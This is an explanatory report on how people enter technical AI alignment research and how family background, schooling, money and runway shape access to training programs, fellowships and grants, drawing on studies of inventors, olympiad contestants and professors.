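# Privilege and access to technical AI alignment research

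## How people enter alignment research, and what counts as privilege

Technical AI alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Interpretability researchers trace the computations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers. Others write tests for dangerous abilities, or design safeguards that should hold even when a model works against them. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had roughly 600 full-time positions in 67 active organizations, about twice the same analyst's estimate for 2022. The analyst looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organization. One commenter noticed that estimates for past years were always revised upward and suspected an undercount of 50 to 100 percent, so the true figure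 could be as high as 1,200.

AI companies, governments, universities, nonprofits and grantmakers pay for alignment research. In the 2025 count, Anthropic had 40 positions, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, while the UK government's AI Security Institute had 50. University groups mostly form around a single professor. Nonprofits depend on grants. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research organization's backers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Some funding combines public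 and private money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million.

### The steps from first interest to paid work

People in the field call the sequence of steps from first interest to paid research a talent pipeline. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* arranges the available programs by difficulty. A hypothetical candidate can illustrate what each program requires. She is a 27-year-old software engineer who works full-time, is fluent in Python and has no research experience.

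A newcomer first has to learn that the field exists and is open to new people. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, which rests largely on its author's impressions, lists YouTube channels, books, university groups and friends as the usual ways in. One reader replied that a college classmate who worked at Coefficient Giving had sent them the right links, and that without those messages they would very probably have gone no further. This is a single case, and the reader wanted a grantmaking job, but it shows that luck can matter even at this first step.

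Her first formal step is probably *Technical AI Safety*, a free online course from the training organization BlueDot Impact. It takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks, and on the longer schedule she can do it in the evenings. She needs only a basic understanding of how language models learn, which she can get from another two-hour course. BlueDot says its early-career applicants should be students at a top university or recent graduates, but it tells everyone else to apply anyway.

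Next she has to learn machine learning engineering. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches it in London over four to five weeks and expected to take about 30 people in autumn 2026. Applicants complete a form, a coding test and an interview. ARENA covers travel, visa costs, housing and food, but it pays no stipend. An engineer with a job needs four to five weeks of leave or has to resign, and she still has to pay her rent at home. ARENA's material is free online, so she can also study it alone. The *Roadmap* advises people who do this to join a study group to stay motivated.

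She still lacks a piece of research with her name on it. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs beginners with mentors for three months of remote, part-time work, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Kairos, which runs SPAR, announced $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving for two years. Participants receive no pay. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, they choose to commit between 5 and 20 hours a week, or roughly 65 to 260 hours over a round. The *Roadmap* estimates that about a fifth of the people who applied to three to five projects in autumn 2025 got in. It also warns that the first attempt may yield nothing publishable, so participants are likely to need several rounds in a row.

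Full-time fellowships come next, and these pay their participants. MATS, a large fellowship that matches fellows with established researchers, paid $5,000 a month for ten weeks in autumn 2026, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Fellows work in Berkeley or London, and MATS allows remote participation only case by case. LASR Labs offers £11,000 for thirteen weeks in person in London. Competition is severe, with about 2,200 applicants for some 120 offers at MATS in summer 2026. The *Roadmap* estimates, from anecdote, that the median person accepted to this kind of fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or something equivalent. MATS does welcome technical researchers with no machine learning experience who can show strong reasoning, but a program may be open to such candidates and still fill most places with published ones.

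A fellowship ends after a few months. According to its *Summer 2026* page, MATS will extend some fellowships by six months or more. Everyone else looks for a job or a grant, usually with a reference from their mentor. One commenter on the *Complete overview* said, without giving a source, that each job gets 300 to 500 applicants. Fewer funders now make grants to individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave away $5 to $6 million a year until 2024, much of it to people working on their own, closed in August 2026. A month later, Coefficient Giving handed its career-transition program to BlueDot. BlueDot's own transition grants generally start at $20,000, and Manifund reports an average wait of 12 days for a decision. The *Roadmap* estimates that the whole move into full-time work takes several months if things go well and a year or more in the median case.

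### What the alumni record shows

Careers may follow this ladder only loosely. The best evidence is a dataset one researcher assembled by hand from LinkedIn. It covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, chosen because each could lead straight to a job: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBSS. Several of these programs train people for policy or journalism, so the totals describe AI safety as a whole, not just technical research.

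Of the 647 fellows, 80 (12.4%) had held another AI safety fellowship beforehand and 72 (11.1%) held one afterwards. In total, 139 (21.5%) held at least one other fellowship before or after. Among MATS fellows, 15.1% had an earlier fellowship and 6.9% a later one. At ERA, 9.5% had an earlier one and 20.2% a later one, which suggests that people use it as a stepping stone. Among technical programs, the most common overlaps were between MATS and SPAR (13 people), MATS and AI Safety Camp (9), and MATS and ARENA (7).

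These shares are surprisingly low if the *Roadmap* is right that newcomers need several smaller programs first. Perhaps most fellows come from doctoral programs or industry and skip the smaller programs. Or perhaps they attended them but left them off their profiles, as the dataset's compiler thinks people often do with less selective programs. The shares are consistent with both explanations, but the difference matters for access. If the smaller programs are mainly for people without a research degree, the unpaid periods along that route fall on the candidates who start furthest from the field.

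About 80% of the group were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The compiler later estimated that another 4.5%, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. The compiler made both estimates quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and judging by eye what counted as AI safety work.

The dataset includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which its compiler guesses is between a third and a half of all alumni. For MATS it has 218 people, while the program's own count is 446. People who left the field have less reason to keep the fellowship on their profiles, so the 80% is probably too high. The dataset also omits everyone a program rejected and everyone who never applied, who are the people one would most want to know about when asking who gets shut out.

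### What privilege means and how it acts

In this report, privilege means an unearned advantage that raises a person's chance of entering the field at a given level of ability and effort. *On Privilege*, an essay on an internet forum, defines it as an advantage that its holder does not notice, and includes intelligence as an example. A commenter objected that the term originally meant a special right granted by others, and preferred the word "advantage". Whether the holder notices the advantage makes little difference to the outcome, since six months of savings pay the rent either way. This report's definition excludes intelligence because it compares people of equal ability.

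"Ability" here means what a person could do with the same training and time as anyone else, as distinct from skill, which is what they can do today. Much of privilege consists of advantages that help turn ability into skill, such as good mathematics teaching, a quiet room, a parent who programs, or a summer free of paid work. The founder of Algoverse, a company that sells research mentoring to students, commented under the *Roadmap* that the students who won the few AI research openings at Berkeley came disproportionately from wealthy backgrounds, and named several private schools. The founder was defending the company's fees and offered no figures, so this is one interested person's recollection. If it is accurate, some of those students will have become better researchers through the experience, and would then do better even on a perfectly fair test.

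Privilege also affects who can apply. Someone with all the skills a fellowship requires may be unable to leave a job for ten weeks, travel to London, or get a visa, or may not hear of the deadline in time. Because these people never apply, a program wouldn't detect their exclusion by reviewing its admissions decisions, however carefully.

The remaining way privilege affects entry is through selectors' judgment. One of two equally skilled applicants may have more legible evidence, meaning proof of ability that a stranger can check quickly, such as a degree from a famous university, a paper, or a referee whose name the reviewer recognizes. Reviewers with hundreds of applications to read have good reason to rely on this evidence, but doing so is unfair when it reflects opportunity and they treat it as talent.

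The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. Hiding applicants' names and universities from reviewers could reduce the influence of prestige, but it wouldn't help people who haven't learned linear algebra or can't cover their rent. Stipends and help with visas bring in people who could not otherwise apply, but they don't change how reviewers judge applicants. Closing gaps in skill requires teaching and paid time to learn, well before people apply, and a more accurate test may even make those gaps more visible in the results. A program that chooses a remedy before finding out where it loses people could spend a lot of money with little effect.

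A single résumé item can reflect skill, privilege and prestige. Writing a first-author paper, for example, teaches the author something, but it also takes months of unpaid time and a willing supervisor. The finished paper then impresses reviewers more than the skill it demonstrates warrants. Nobody can tell from the paper how much each of these contributes to that impression.

### How small advantages multiply

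A modest advantage at each step can produce a large one over the whole route. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the route has five steps and that a candidate with some privilege passes each with a probability of 50%, while an equally able candidate without it passes each with a probability of 40%. The chance of getting through all five is the product of the five chances:

- with the advantage, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or 3.1%
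- without it, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.010, or 1.0%

The final gap is threefold, though the difference at any single step would not look dramatic. One group passes each of the five steps at 1.25 times the other's rate, and 1.25 to the fifth power is about 3.05. The gap depends only on this ratio, so a step that admits 5% of one group and 4% of the other contributes as much to it as a step that admits 50% and 40%.

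The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that passing one does not change a candidate's chance at the next. Real steps are not independent, for two reasons that have opposite effects on the gap, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. If less advantaged candidates face a harder test early on, those who pass may be stronger on average than their competitors, which should narrow the gap at later steps. But success also produces credentials that help with the next application. MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni in 2025 and asked how the program had helped them. Increased research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger résumé had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The 123 respondents chose to take part and probably include a disproportionate share of successful fellows, so the counts are weak evidence about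 the typical fellow. Still, they suggest that a place at MATS improves a person's later chances by more than the skill it adds, which would widen the gap.

Having the means to keep trying could matter more than any bias in a single decision, especially on a route where people are normally expected to do several rounds of unpaid research. If everyone has a 50% chance of passing each of five steps on any one attempt, a person with the money and time for only one attempt at each step has a 3.1% chance of passing all five. An equally able person who can make a second attempt at each step has a 75% chance of passing each one and a 23.7% chance of passing all five, assuming the attempts are independent. That assumption probably overstates her chances, since whatever sank her first application may also sink the second. Some people also face fewer steps. The *Roadmap* advises machine learning researchers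 with several publications to apply directly to the top fellowships or to jobs.

### What data exist

The rates in these examples are hypothetical because observed figures are missing. The 2025 count of the field gives the number of positions at each organization but no information about the people who fill them. The LinkedIn dataset records which fellowships people held. MATS breaks down its alumni's publications, funding and employers by cohort, but not by gender, race or family background. Acceptance rates are available for a few programs, and stipends for most. Programs have also reported some figures on their participants' gender, race and degrees. These help with some questions about access but are a poor guide to class, because someone with a doctorate may be the child of two professors or the first in the family to finish school.

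No AI safety fellowship or training program appears to have published data on the income or education of its applicants' or fellows' parents. Any claim about how many applicants or alignment researchers grew up poor is therefore a guess or an inference from studies of other scientists. A program could easily ask about parents' education on its application form and compare the people who apply with the people it accepts, but the data would not cover people who never applied.

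## Family background, schooling and early choices

Data on the parents of alignment researchers is lacking, so evidence on family background has to come from studies of inventors, mathematicians and professors. These studies are relevant to alignment because the field hires heavily from the university departments that train computer scientists and mathematicians, so anything that narrows the supply of those graduates also narrows the supply of alignment researchers.

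An advantage in childhood becomes a skill through ordinary steps. Ruth and Carl are hypothetical twelve-year-olds of equal ability. Ruth's mother writes software, and her school teaches calculus, so she arrives at university able to program and ready for linear algebra and probability. Machine learning depends on this mathematics because running a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication and training one requires calculus. By her second year she is useful to a professor's research group, and by graduation she has an academic reference and perhaps a paper. Carl's school stops before calculus, and nobody he knows does research. He likes history, earns a good degree in it and never writes a program. A reviewer who compares them at 22 will correctly see a large difference in skill.

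Ruth saw technical work up close and knew it was a possible career. She also had good teaching, a computer and free afternoons. Researchers struggle to measure how much this exposure and these resources each contribute, because families that have one usually have the other, and because children's test scores reflect both as well as ability.

### Children who become inventors

The best-known attempt to separate them, *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019), linked US patent records to tax records and, for some children, to school test scores. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income, according to the summary in *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020). Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as children born in Alabama.

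Ability explains part of the gap in invention between richer and poorer children. Children who did well in mathematics in third grade, at about age eight, were more likely to hold patents as adults, and richer children had higher scores. But the difference in scores accounted for less than a third of the gap. That fraction is hard to interpret, because the scores already reflect home life and some schooling, which overstates the role of ability, while a single test is a noisy measure, which understates it.

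The evidence on exposure comes from families that moved. Children who moved at a young age to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and they tended to patent in the area's specialties. Girls were more likely to invent in a given field if they grew up around women who did so. Seeing particular people do particular work seems to matter in itself. Better schools or richer neighbors might raise a child's chance of inventing something, but they would not explain why a child who grew up among makers of medical devices went on to patent medical devices.

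If that holds for alignment, very few children benefit, because the field is so small that almost none of them grow up near an alignment researcher. Most will have to discover the field at university or online, and having a parent who works in technology makes both more likely. This is an inference from data on patents, and getting a patent is different from getting a place in a research fellowship.

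### Equal scores, unequal careers

Comparing children across countries is harder still, since they take different tests. An exception is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest where each country enters up to six school students and everyone attempts the same six problems for a maximum of 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule used databases of mathematics doctorates and publications to follow all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000.

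Each additional point in a contestant's olympiad score was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate and with 2.6% more publications. Olympiad results are therefore informative for recruiters. At the same score, however, contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to earn a mathematics doctorate, a large gap given that only about 22% of all contestants earned one. They were also about half as likely to earn one from a top-ten department.

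Agarwal and Gaule report that contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries. The 34% is slightly too high because they read a coefficient of −0.337 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The exact conversion gives about 29%. Contestants from middle-income countries showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if everyone had published at the rate of contestants from rich countries, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations.

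The missing mathematicians may have done other valuable work. The researchers searched online for the 2,272 medalists and found no evidence that those from poorer countries were more likely to work in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs. The search would have missed anyone without an online profile, so the question remains open.

Equal scores are not conclusive evidence of equal ability. Contestants from poor countries may train harder because a medal can get them into a good university, in which case the same score would indicate less talent. But rich countries presumably have better training camps and materials, so a contestant who matches their scores without that help is probably more able. The gap could also arise if contestants from poor countries care more about the university place than about mathematics, or if they face weak universities at home or pressure to earn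 money early. Agarwal and Gaule say they cannot identify the cause. Their data limit how much of the gap a lack of exposure to advanced mathematics can explain, since every contestant had already encountered it. But a student can win a medal without ever meeting a research mathematician, so a lack of contact with researchers could still contribute.

Most losses of talent may happen before children reach the olympiad. A contestant needs a teacher who notices them, a national competition and a country that sends a team. At the time of the study, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent one. The study therefore treats its estimates as a lower bound on the effect of growing up in a poor country.

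### Parents who know the profession

Some families can offer advice that money does not easily buy, such as which professor to write to or whether a rejection is worth worrying about. In *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022) surveyed tenure-track professors in eight disciplines at PhD-granting US departments. Of the 7,204 who described their parents' education, 22.2% had a parent with a PhD, while only 0.9% of US adults held one around the time these professors were born. Among computer scientists, the group closest to alignment, 26.0% had a parent with a PhD.

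Morgan and colleagues estimate that professors are between 12 and 25 times as likely as other Americans to have a parent with a PhD. They give a range because the census counts individual adults, whereas a professor has two parents who might hold the degree. Press and blog accounts often repeat only the top figure. The estimate also calls for some care because only 15.4% of the professors approached answered the question, and about a quarter of respondents grew up outside the United States. Neither seems likely to have created a gap this large.

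A large relative advantage can still leave a person with a small chance. The authors use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the child of a PhD holder is to become a professor:

P(professor | PhD parent) = P(PhD parent | professor) × P(professor) / P(PhD parent)

With their rounded figures, the chance that a child of a PhD holder becomes a professor is 0.222 × 0.004 / 0.009, or about 10% (they report 9.5%). Even that is probably too high, because the 0.4% they use for the chance of being a professor is the share of US workers employed anywhere in postsecondary education, and many of those workers are not tenure-track professors. So at least nine in ten children of PhD holders do not become professors.

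The advantage seems to persist after the doctorate. Among people earning PhDs in the US, 11.8% had a parent with a PhD, about half the share among professors, though the two figures cover different mixes of subjects. At top-ranked departments, 29.8% of professors had such a parent, compared with 19.0% at the lowest-ranked. Morgan and colleagues also asked respondents to rate their parents' support for their academic careers from 1 to 5. Those with a PhD parent averaged 4.5, and the rest 3.9. This fits the idea that parents pass on encouragement and inside knowledge. But the survey had no measure of ability, and professors had also grown up in richer neighborhoods than the general public, so the survey cannot separate the effects of advice from those of money or inherited talent.

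John Q (2024), in *Academic nepo babies*, doubted that this is unusual, since most of the farmers he has dealt with come from farm families. Morgan and colleagues cite surveys in which about 12% of US lawyers were the children of lawyers and 20% of Swedish doctors were the children of doctors. These figures are not exactly comparable with their own, because a PhD is a qualification, not an occupation. The comparison is still a fair warning against treating universities as uniquely closed, but it is weaker as a defense of them, because a research field that wants the most able people loses candidates when careers run in families, however common that is elsewhere.

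Many academics believe that background affects who gets into a good university but stops mattering afterward. One professor quoted by the Stone Center (2026) told a survey that "most differences wash out" at that point. *The Class Gap in Career Progression* (Stansbury and Rodriguez, 2026) tests this belief by comparing people who earned PhDs in the same field at the same institution. Those who were the first in their family to finish college were 10% less likely to have tenure at a research-intensive university than classmates who had a parent with a non-PhD graduate degree, and they earned 3% less.

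The advantaged classmates had a parent who was a lawyer, a physician or a schoolteacher with a master's degree, so a parent's experience of a doctorate cannot explain the gap. The gap is also far smaller than the one between professors and the general public, as one would expect if most of the sorting happens before the doctorate.

Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues (2025) find in *Climbing the Ivory Tower* that people from poorer families have been severely underrepresented among US academics for seven decades. They describe their dataset as the largest on the backgrounds of US academics. None of this work covers researchers at AI companies or nonprofits, where most alignment jobs are. A parent's knowledge of academic customs may matter less at an employer that hires people without doctorates, but nobody has measured whether it does.

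### What a famous university adds

Selectors rarely know what an applicant's parents did, but they do see which university the applicant attended. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,320 applications to one leading US economics PhD program and traced where the applicants ended up. Overall, 20.7% went to a top-ten program, compared with 44.4% of graduates of the Ivy League universities, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago, a group the paper calls Ivy Plus.

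Ivy Plus graduates had better test scores and better-known referees. After Bai and colleagues adjusted for test scores, the content of reference letters, the number of applicants each referee recommended, sex and citizenship, an Ivy Plus degree was still associated with roughly twice the odds of reaching a top-ten program.

Bai and colleagues warn against calling the remaining advantage favoritism, because Ivy Plus graduates had already passed a severe selection when they applied to college. Their degree may therefore carry information about skill that test scores and letters don't capture. The researchers conclude that they "cannot reject the hypothesis that admission committees use information efficiently and fairly". As support, they note that Ivy Plus graduates were also more likely to become assistant professors at top-ten departments. This is fairly weak evidence of skill, because only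 52 of the 2,456 applicants whose careers they traced obtained such a post, and the committees that hired them may have admired the same universities as the committees that admitted them.

Even if selection committees are right about which universities have stronger students on average, they put able people who studied elsewhere at a disadvantage. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual partly by the average of a group. A student may have chosen a university at 17 because it was near home or because nobody suggested another, but evaluators will continue to treat that choice as evidence of talent.

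An outside test can make the name of a person's university matter less. Bai and colleagues cite Colombia, where an elite degree mattered less to people entering the labor market after the government introduced a national exam for students finishing college. They also predict that graduate programs that stop requiring a standardized test will rely more on the name of an applicant's university. A coding test like ARENA's gives applicants to alignment programs some opportunity to show their ability without an elite degree, provided they have had the chance to learn to code.

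### Olympiads, camps and student groups

People concerned about AI risk have long looked for recruits among young mathematicians. In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a $28,000 grant to give olympiad winners copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human preferences and later founded the Alignment Research Center, won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2008. One medalist's career doesn't show that the olympiad is a good place to recruit, but the finding that scores predict research output is a reason to try, even though recruiters will overlook talented students whom the contest missed.

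SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, and its European counterpart ESPR are summer camps where teenagers who are strong in mathematics study probability, reasoning and related subjects. The camps can introduce a seventeen-year-old to people who work on AI safety, which few schools can do, although they are not alignment courses. Coefficient Giving has funded both, and neither charges for tuition. But a teenager must still hear about the camp, do well on difficult mathematics questions and be comfortable in English, all of which depend on the schooling they have already had.

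It is unclear whether the camps change anyone's career. Many of the teenagers they choose would probably have gone to strong universities anyway, and might have found the field on their own. To find out, the organizers would have to compare the students they accepted with similar applicants they narrowly turned down. Neither camp appears to have published such a comparison.

University students usually come to alignment research through a student group that runs introductory courses and reading groups. Some of the best-established groups are at MIT, Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. Coefficient Giving has paid student organizers, and Kairos also supports groups. Students elsewhere can take much the same introductory course online through BlueDot, but in-person advice on applications from older students who have already applied to the fellowships is harder to replace. The groups therefore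 mostly help people whose degrees already impress reviewers. An organizer could defend this as an efficient use of money, since a selective university gathers many promising students in one place. That argument is reasonable for a single group with a small budget, but when every funder follows it, able students at other universities are left without a group.

The internet forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers post and debate drafts, are far more open. Anyone can read them without paying or showing a credential, so a student in Lagos can read a post on the same day as a student in Berkeley. The discussion is in English and assumes a lot of mathematics and jargon, so newcomers need time and a solid education to follow it. The forums do little for people who lack resources, but they are probably the field's best way to reach people who wouldn't otherwise be exposed to it.

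### Starting at 25 or 35

Suppose Carl, who studied history, comes across one of these forums at 35 and wants to do alignment research. Learning the mathematics and programming he missed might take him, say, 600 hours. Ruth covered them during her degree, with teachers to correct her and exams to keep her on schedule. If Carl has a job and can spare eight hours a week, he would need 75 weeks before he could begin the research projects that fellowship selectors want to see. The subjects also build on one another, so he cannot make much progress in machine learning while he is weak in linear algebra.

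At 18, Carl could have switched subjects by filling in a different form. Switching later is harder, and missing references are harder to make up than missing knowledge. PhD programs expect letters from academics who know the applicant's work, and the economics program that Bai and colleagues studied required at least three. Carl's lecturers taught him history and may not remember him. A second degree would give him new referees as well as the coursework, but it would cost him years of earnings, and his first degree may also limit the visas open to him.

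Alignment is easier to enter late than most sciences. It requires no license or degree, and a beginner can study much of the material for free. Chris Olah, who helped found both interpretability research and Anthropic, has no university degree. Adam Jermyn worked as an astrophysicist before he joined Anthropic's interpretability team.

Both men had earlier advantages, however. As a young man, Olah received a Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 to people who skipped or left college to pursue their own projects. Jermyn was already a trained scientist. Their cases show that people can enter the field with unusual credentials, but not how often a late start succeeds, because people who studied for a year and gave up leave no public record.

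The field's openness seems to help most when people move into it from other technical work. A physicist already has the mathematics and the habits of research. The 27-year-old engineer has to find her way through the training programs, but she can already program, and her current employer's name may reassure a reviewer. Carl has none of these advantages. Free materials save him tuition fees, but he still has to judge for himself what to learn and whether his work is any good, while Ruth could ask her mother.

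## The cost of the period before a first paid position

Newcomers have to cover rent and food through months of study and research before their first paid position. Those with savings or generous parents can work on alignment full-time, while everyone else has to fit the work around a job.

In May 2023, a programmer who wanted to enter the field described how the need to pay rent can keep a person out of it. Earning a living from alignment research takes a grant or a job, and funders and employers want legible evidence of ability before they offer either. Producing that evidence means reading other people's research, writing up ideas and finishing technical projects, all of which require long stretches of clear thought. A full-time job takes up much of the time and energy for this work, so the evidence accumulates slowly and the person stays in the job.

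The programmer had a computer science degree and a comfortable remote job, but was tired after work, partly because of sleep and attention difficulties. The evidence was even harder to produce for someone cautious about sharing ideas, because some ideas about alignment could also help companies build more capable AI, and a person who keeps such ideas private has nothing to show a funder. This is the account of one person, who still hoped to be working in the field full-time within a year or two.

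By a rough count, the 27-year-old engineer needs 255 to 490 hours: 30 for BlueDot's course, 160 to 200 to cover what ARENA teaches in four to five weeks (at 40 hours a week), and 65 to 260 for one round of SPAR. If her job leaves her eight hours a week, that takes 32 to 61 weeks. Someone free to work 40 hours a week could put in the same hours in 6 to 12 weeks, although SPAR's three-month schedule would hold them up.

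### Living on grants

A few people escape the loop by persuading a funder to pay for their own research. John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) describes that life at its most attractive. Wentworth, then 29, set his own research agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually heard back in about a month. He had received several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was then complaining that it had too few good projects to fund.

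Writing an application took only a day because the applicant had already done most of the work. Based on a conversation with one of the fund's managers, Wentworth listed three ways to convince the fund: show a real grasp of the alignment problem in the application, provide a reference from someone the managers trusted, or point to public writing that showed the same grasp. He expected newcomers to rely mainly on public writing, which nobody pays them to produce.

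Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019. He tried several other things that year, and guessed that someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted would need only a few months, though that background included undergraduate coursework he compared to a PhD program. He does not explain what he lived on, but a data scientist can save up for a year without pay more easily than most people.

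His route was open to a fair number of people at the time. The Long-Term Future Fund reported accepting 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, with a median response time of 29 days. By comparison, Astral Codex Ten, a blog that funds projects in any field, made 42 grants from 654 applications, or 6.4%, according to its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). The Long-Term Future Fund's grants could also support a person in an expensive city. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the fund's fictionalized account of applications its managers narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a request for $60,000 for six months of independent research.

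That fund has closed. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that its managers thought their other work was more valuable, and that some kinds of grants, including those to individuals, created legal complications for the charity that housed it. EA Funds, the charity's grantmaking arm, has started a Transformative AI Fund to replace it. Individuals can apply at any time, and most grants will be below $150,000. But the new fund began with about $1 million, enough for 27 grants of the average size its predecessor made in 2022 and early 2023, and it has not yet promised decision times.

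Lightcone Commons, a new platform that pools money from several donors, also accepts applications from individuals. It expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to run a new round about every three months. Coefficient Giving funds individuals who help build the field, but its average grant is around $300,000 and most decisions take up to three months, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*.

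BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* describes what may be the closest current equivalent to Wentworth's grants. The grants go up to $200,000, and a decision takes about two weeks. BlueDot has made 84 of them worth $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. An applicant with strong evidence can therefore get as much money as Wentworth did, and sooner. BlueDot's grants differ mainly in covering a defined period of transition, so a researcher who wants to stay independent will have to find another funder afterward.

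More philanthropic money is coming, but it may be slow to reach individuals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, argues that grantmaking is limited by a shortage of people who can vet applications, and expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. At $30,000 per person, that would mean reviewing and approving more than 1,000 grants, which gives the grantmaker good reason to prefer funding organizations.

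### What courses and fellowships pay

Short intensive courses cover most of participants' expenses but do not replace their wages. ML4Good's bootcamps, held in several countries, provide teaching, lodging and meals, and participants pay for their own travel unless they need help. *Apply for ARBOx4* describes similar terms for a course in Oxford. According to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, the program pays for computing, software and other project expenses, but not for participants' time.

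Full-time fellowships pay wages. The table below gives recent terms. Those for MATS come from its *Frequently asked questions* and its call for applications, and those for the Anthropic Fellows Program come from Anthropic's listing. The terms for Pivotal, a London fellowship, come from a listing on Opportunities for Youth (2026), a weaker source.

| Program | Length and hours | Pay | Housing, food and travel | Compute |
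|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, *Technical AI Safety* | 30 hours, online | None | Not needed | None listed |
| ML4Good, September 2026 | 9 days, in person | None listed | Housing and meals; help with travel in cases of need | None listed |
| ARENA, 2026 | 4–5 weeks full-time, London | None | Housing, food and travel | None listed |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week, remote | None | Not needed | Project expenses |
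| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks, London | £6,000–£8,000 | £2,000 for housing, weekday meals, travel | Included |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 13 weeks full-time, London | £11,000 | Food and travel; fellows pay rent from the stipend | None listed |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, 40 hours a week, Berkeley or London | $19,200 | Housing, weekday meals, travel | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks |
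| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months, 40 hours a week | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | None listed | About $15,000 a month |

Pay varies widely between fellowships. Anthropic pays its London fellows £2,310 a week, nearly three times LASR Labs' stipend of £846 a week. In *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, Rumage (2026) puts the US total at a little over $65,000 for the four months, though fellows need existing work authorization. MATS pays less but adds housing. Its stipend for the twelve-week program was $15,000 in summer 2026 and will be $19,200 in winter 2027, an increase of 28%.

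Fellows are also fairly likely to keep an income after the program. MATS accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for its extension, which provides a stipend and housing for another six or twelve months. Opportunities for Youth puts the figure for Pivotal at 70% to 90%. Anthropic reports that over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time job offer, while Rumage reports 25% to 50%. Most of the financial risk therefore comes before the first paid position.

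Even a successful applicant waits months to be paid. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 program closed on September 6, offers go out in November, and the program starts on January 19. Someone who left her job to prepare and applied on the last day would need another four and a half months of savings to reach the start date, even if she got in on her first attempt.

### How long a person can afford to keep applying

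Runway is the number of months a person can live without income, using savings or support from others. A simplified example shows how much it matters. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so suppose that a round of applications takes place every four months. Suppose also that a candidate who works full-time on her research has a 25% chance of winning a paid place somewhere in each round, and that the rounds are independent. Her chance of winning at least one place in *n* rounds is then

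1 − 0.75ⁿ

A candidate who can go 4 months without pay can enter one application round and has a 25% chance of getting a first paid position. One who can go 12 months can enter three rounds and has a 58% chance, and one who can go 24 months can enter six and has an 82% chance. The three candidates are equally able, so their chances differ only because of how long each can go without pay.

The 25% is an assumption. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 5.5% of applicants, so a candidate would have to apply to about five equally selective programs in each round to reach 25%. If she applied only to MATS, her chances with the same three runways would be 5.5%, 15.5% and 28.6%. The lower acceptance rate reduces everyone's chances but increases the relative advantage of a long runway. The candidate with 24 months is now about five times as likely to succeed as the one with 4 months, up from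 about three times.

In reality the rounds are not independent. Suppose half of the candidates have a 40% chance in every round and the other half have 10%. The average chance in the first round is still 25%, but the average chance of succeeding at least once in six rounds falls from 82% to 71%. But candidates also learn between rounds, and those with a longer runway have more time to improve.

Savings alone are a poor guide to runway. The following four people are also invented, and each has saved $24,000:

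| Situation | Monthly spending | Runway | Chance of a paid place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with parents, pays no rent | $1,000 | 24 months | 82% |
| Rents a room | $2,000 | 12 months | 58% |
| Rents a room, repays $500 of debt and sends $500 to relatives | $3,000 | 8 months | 44% |
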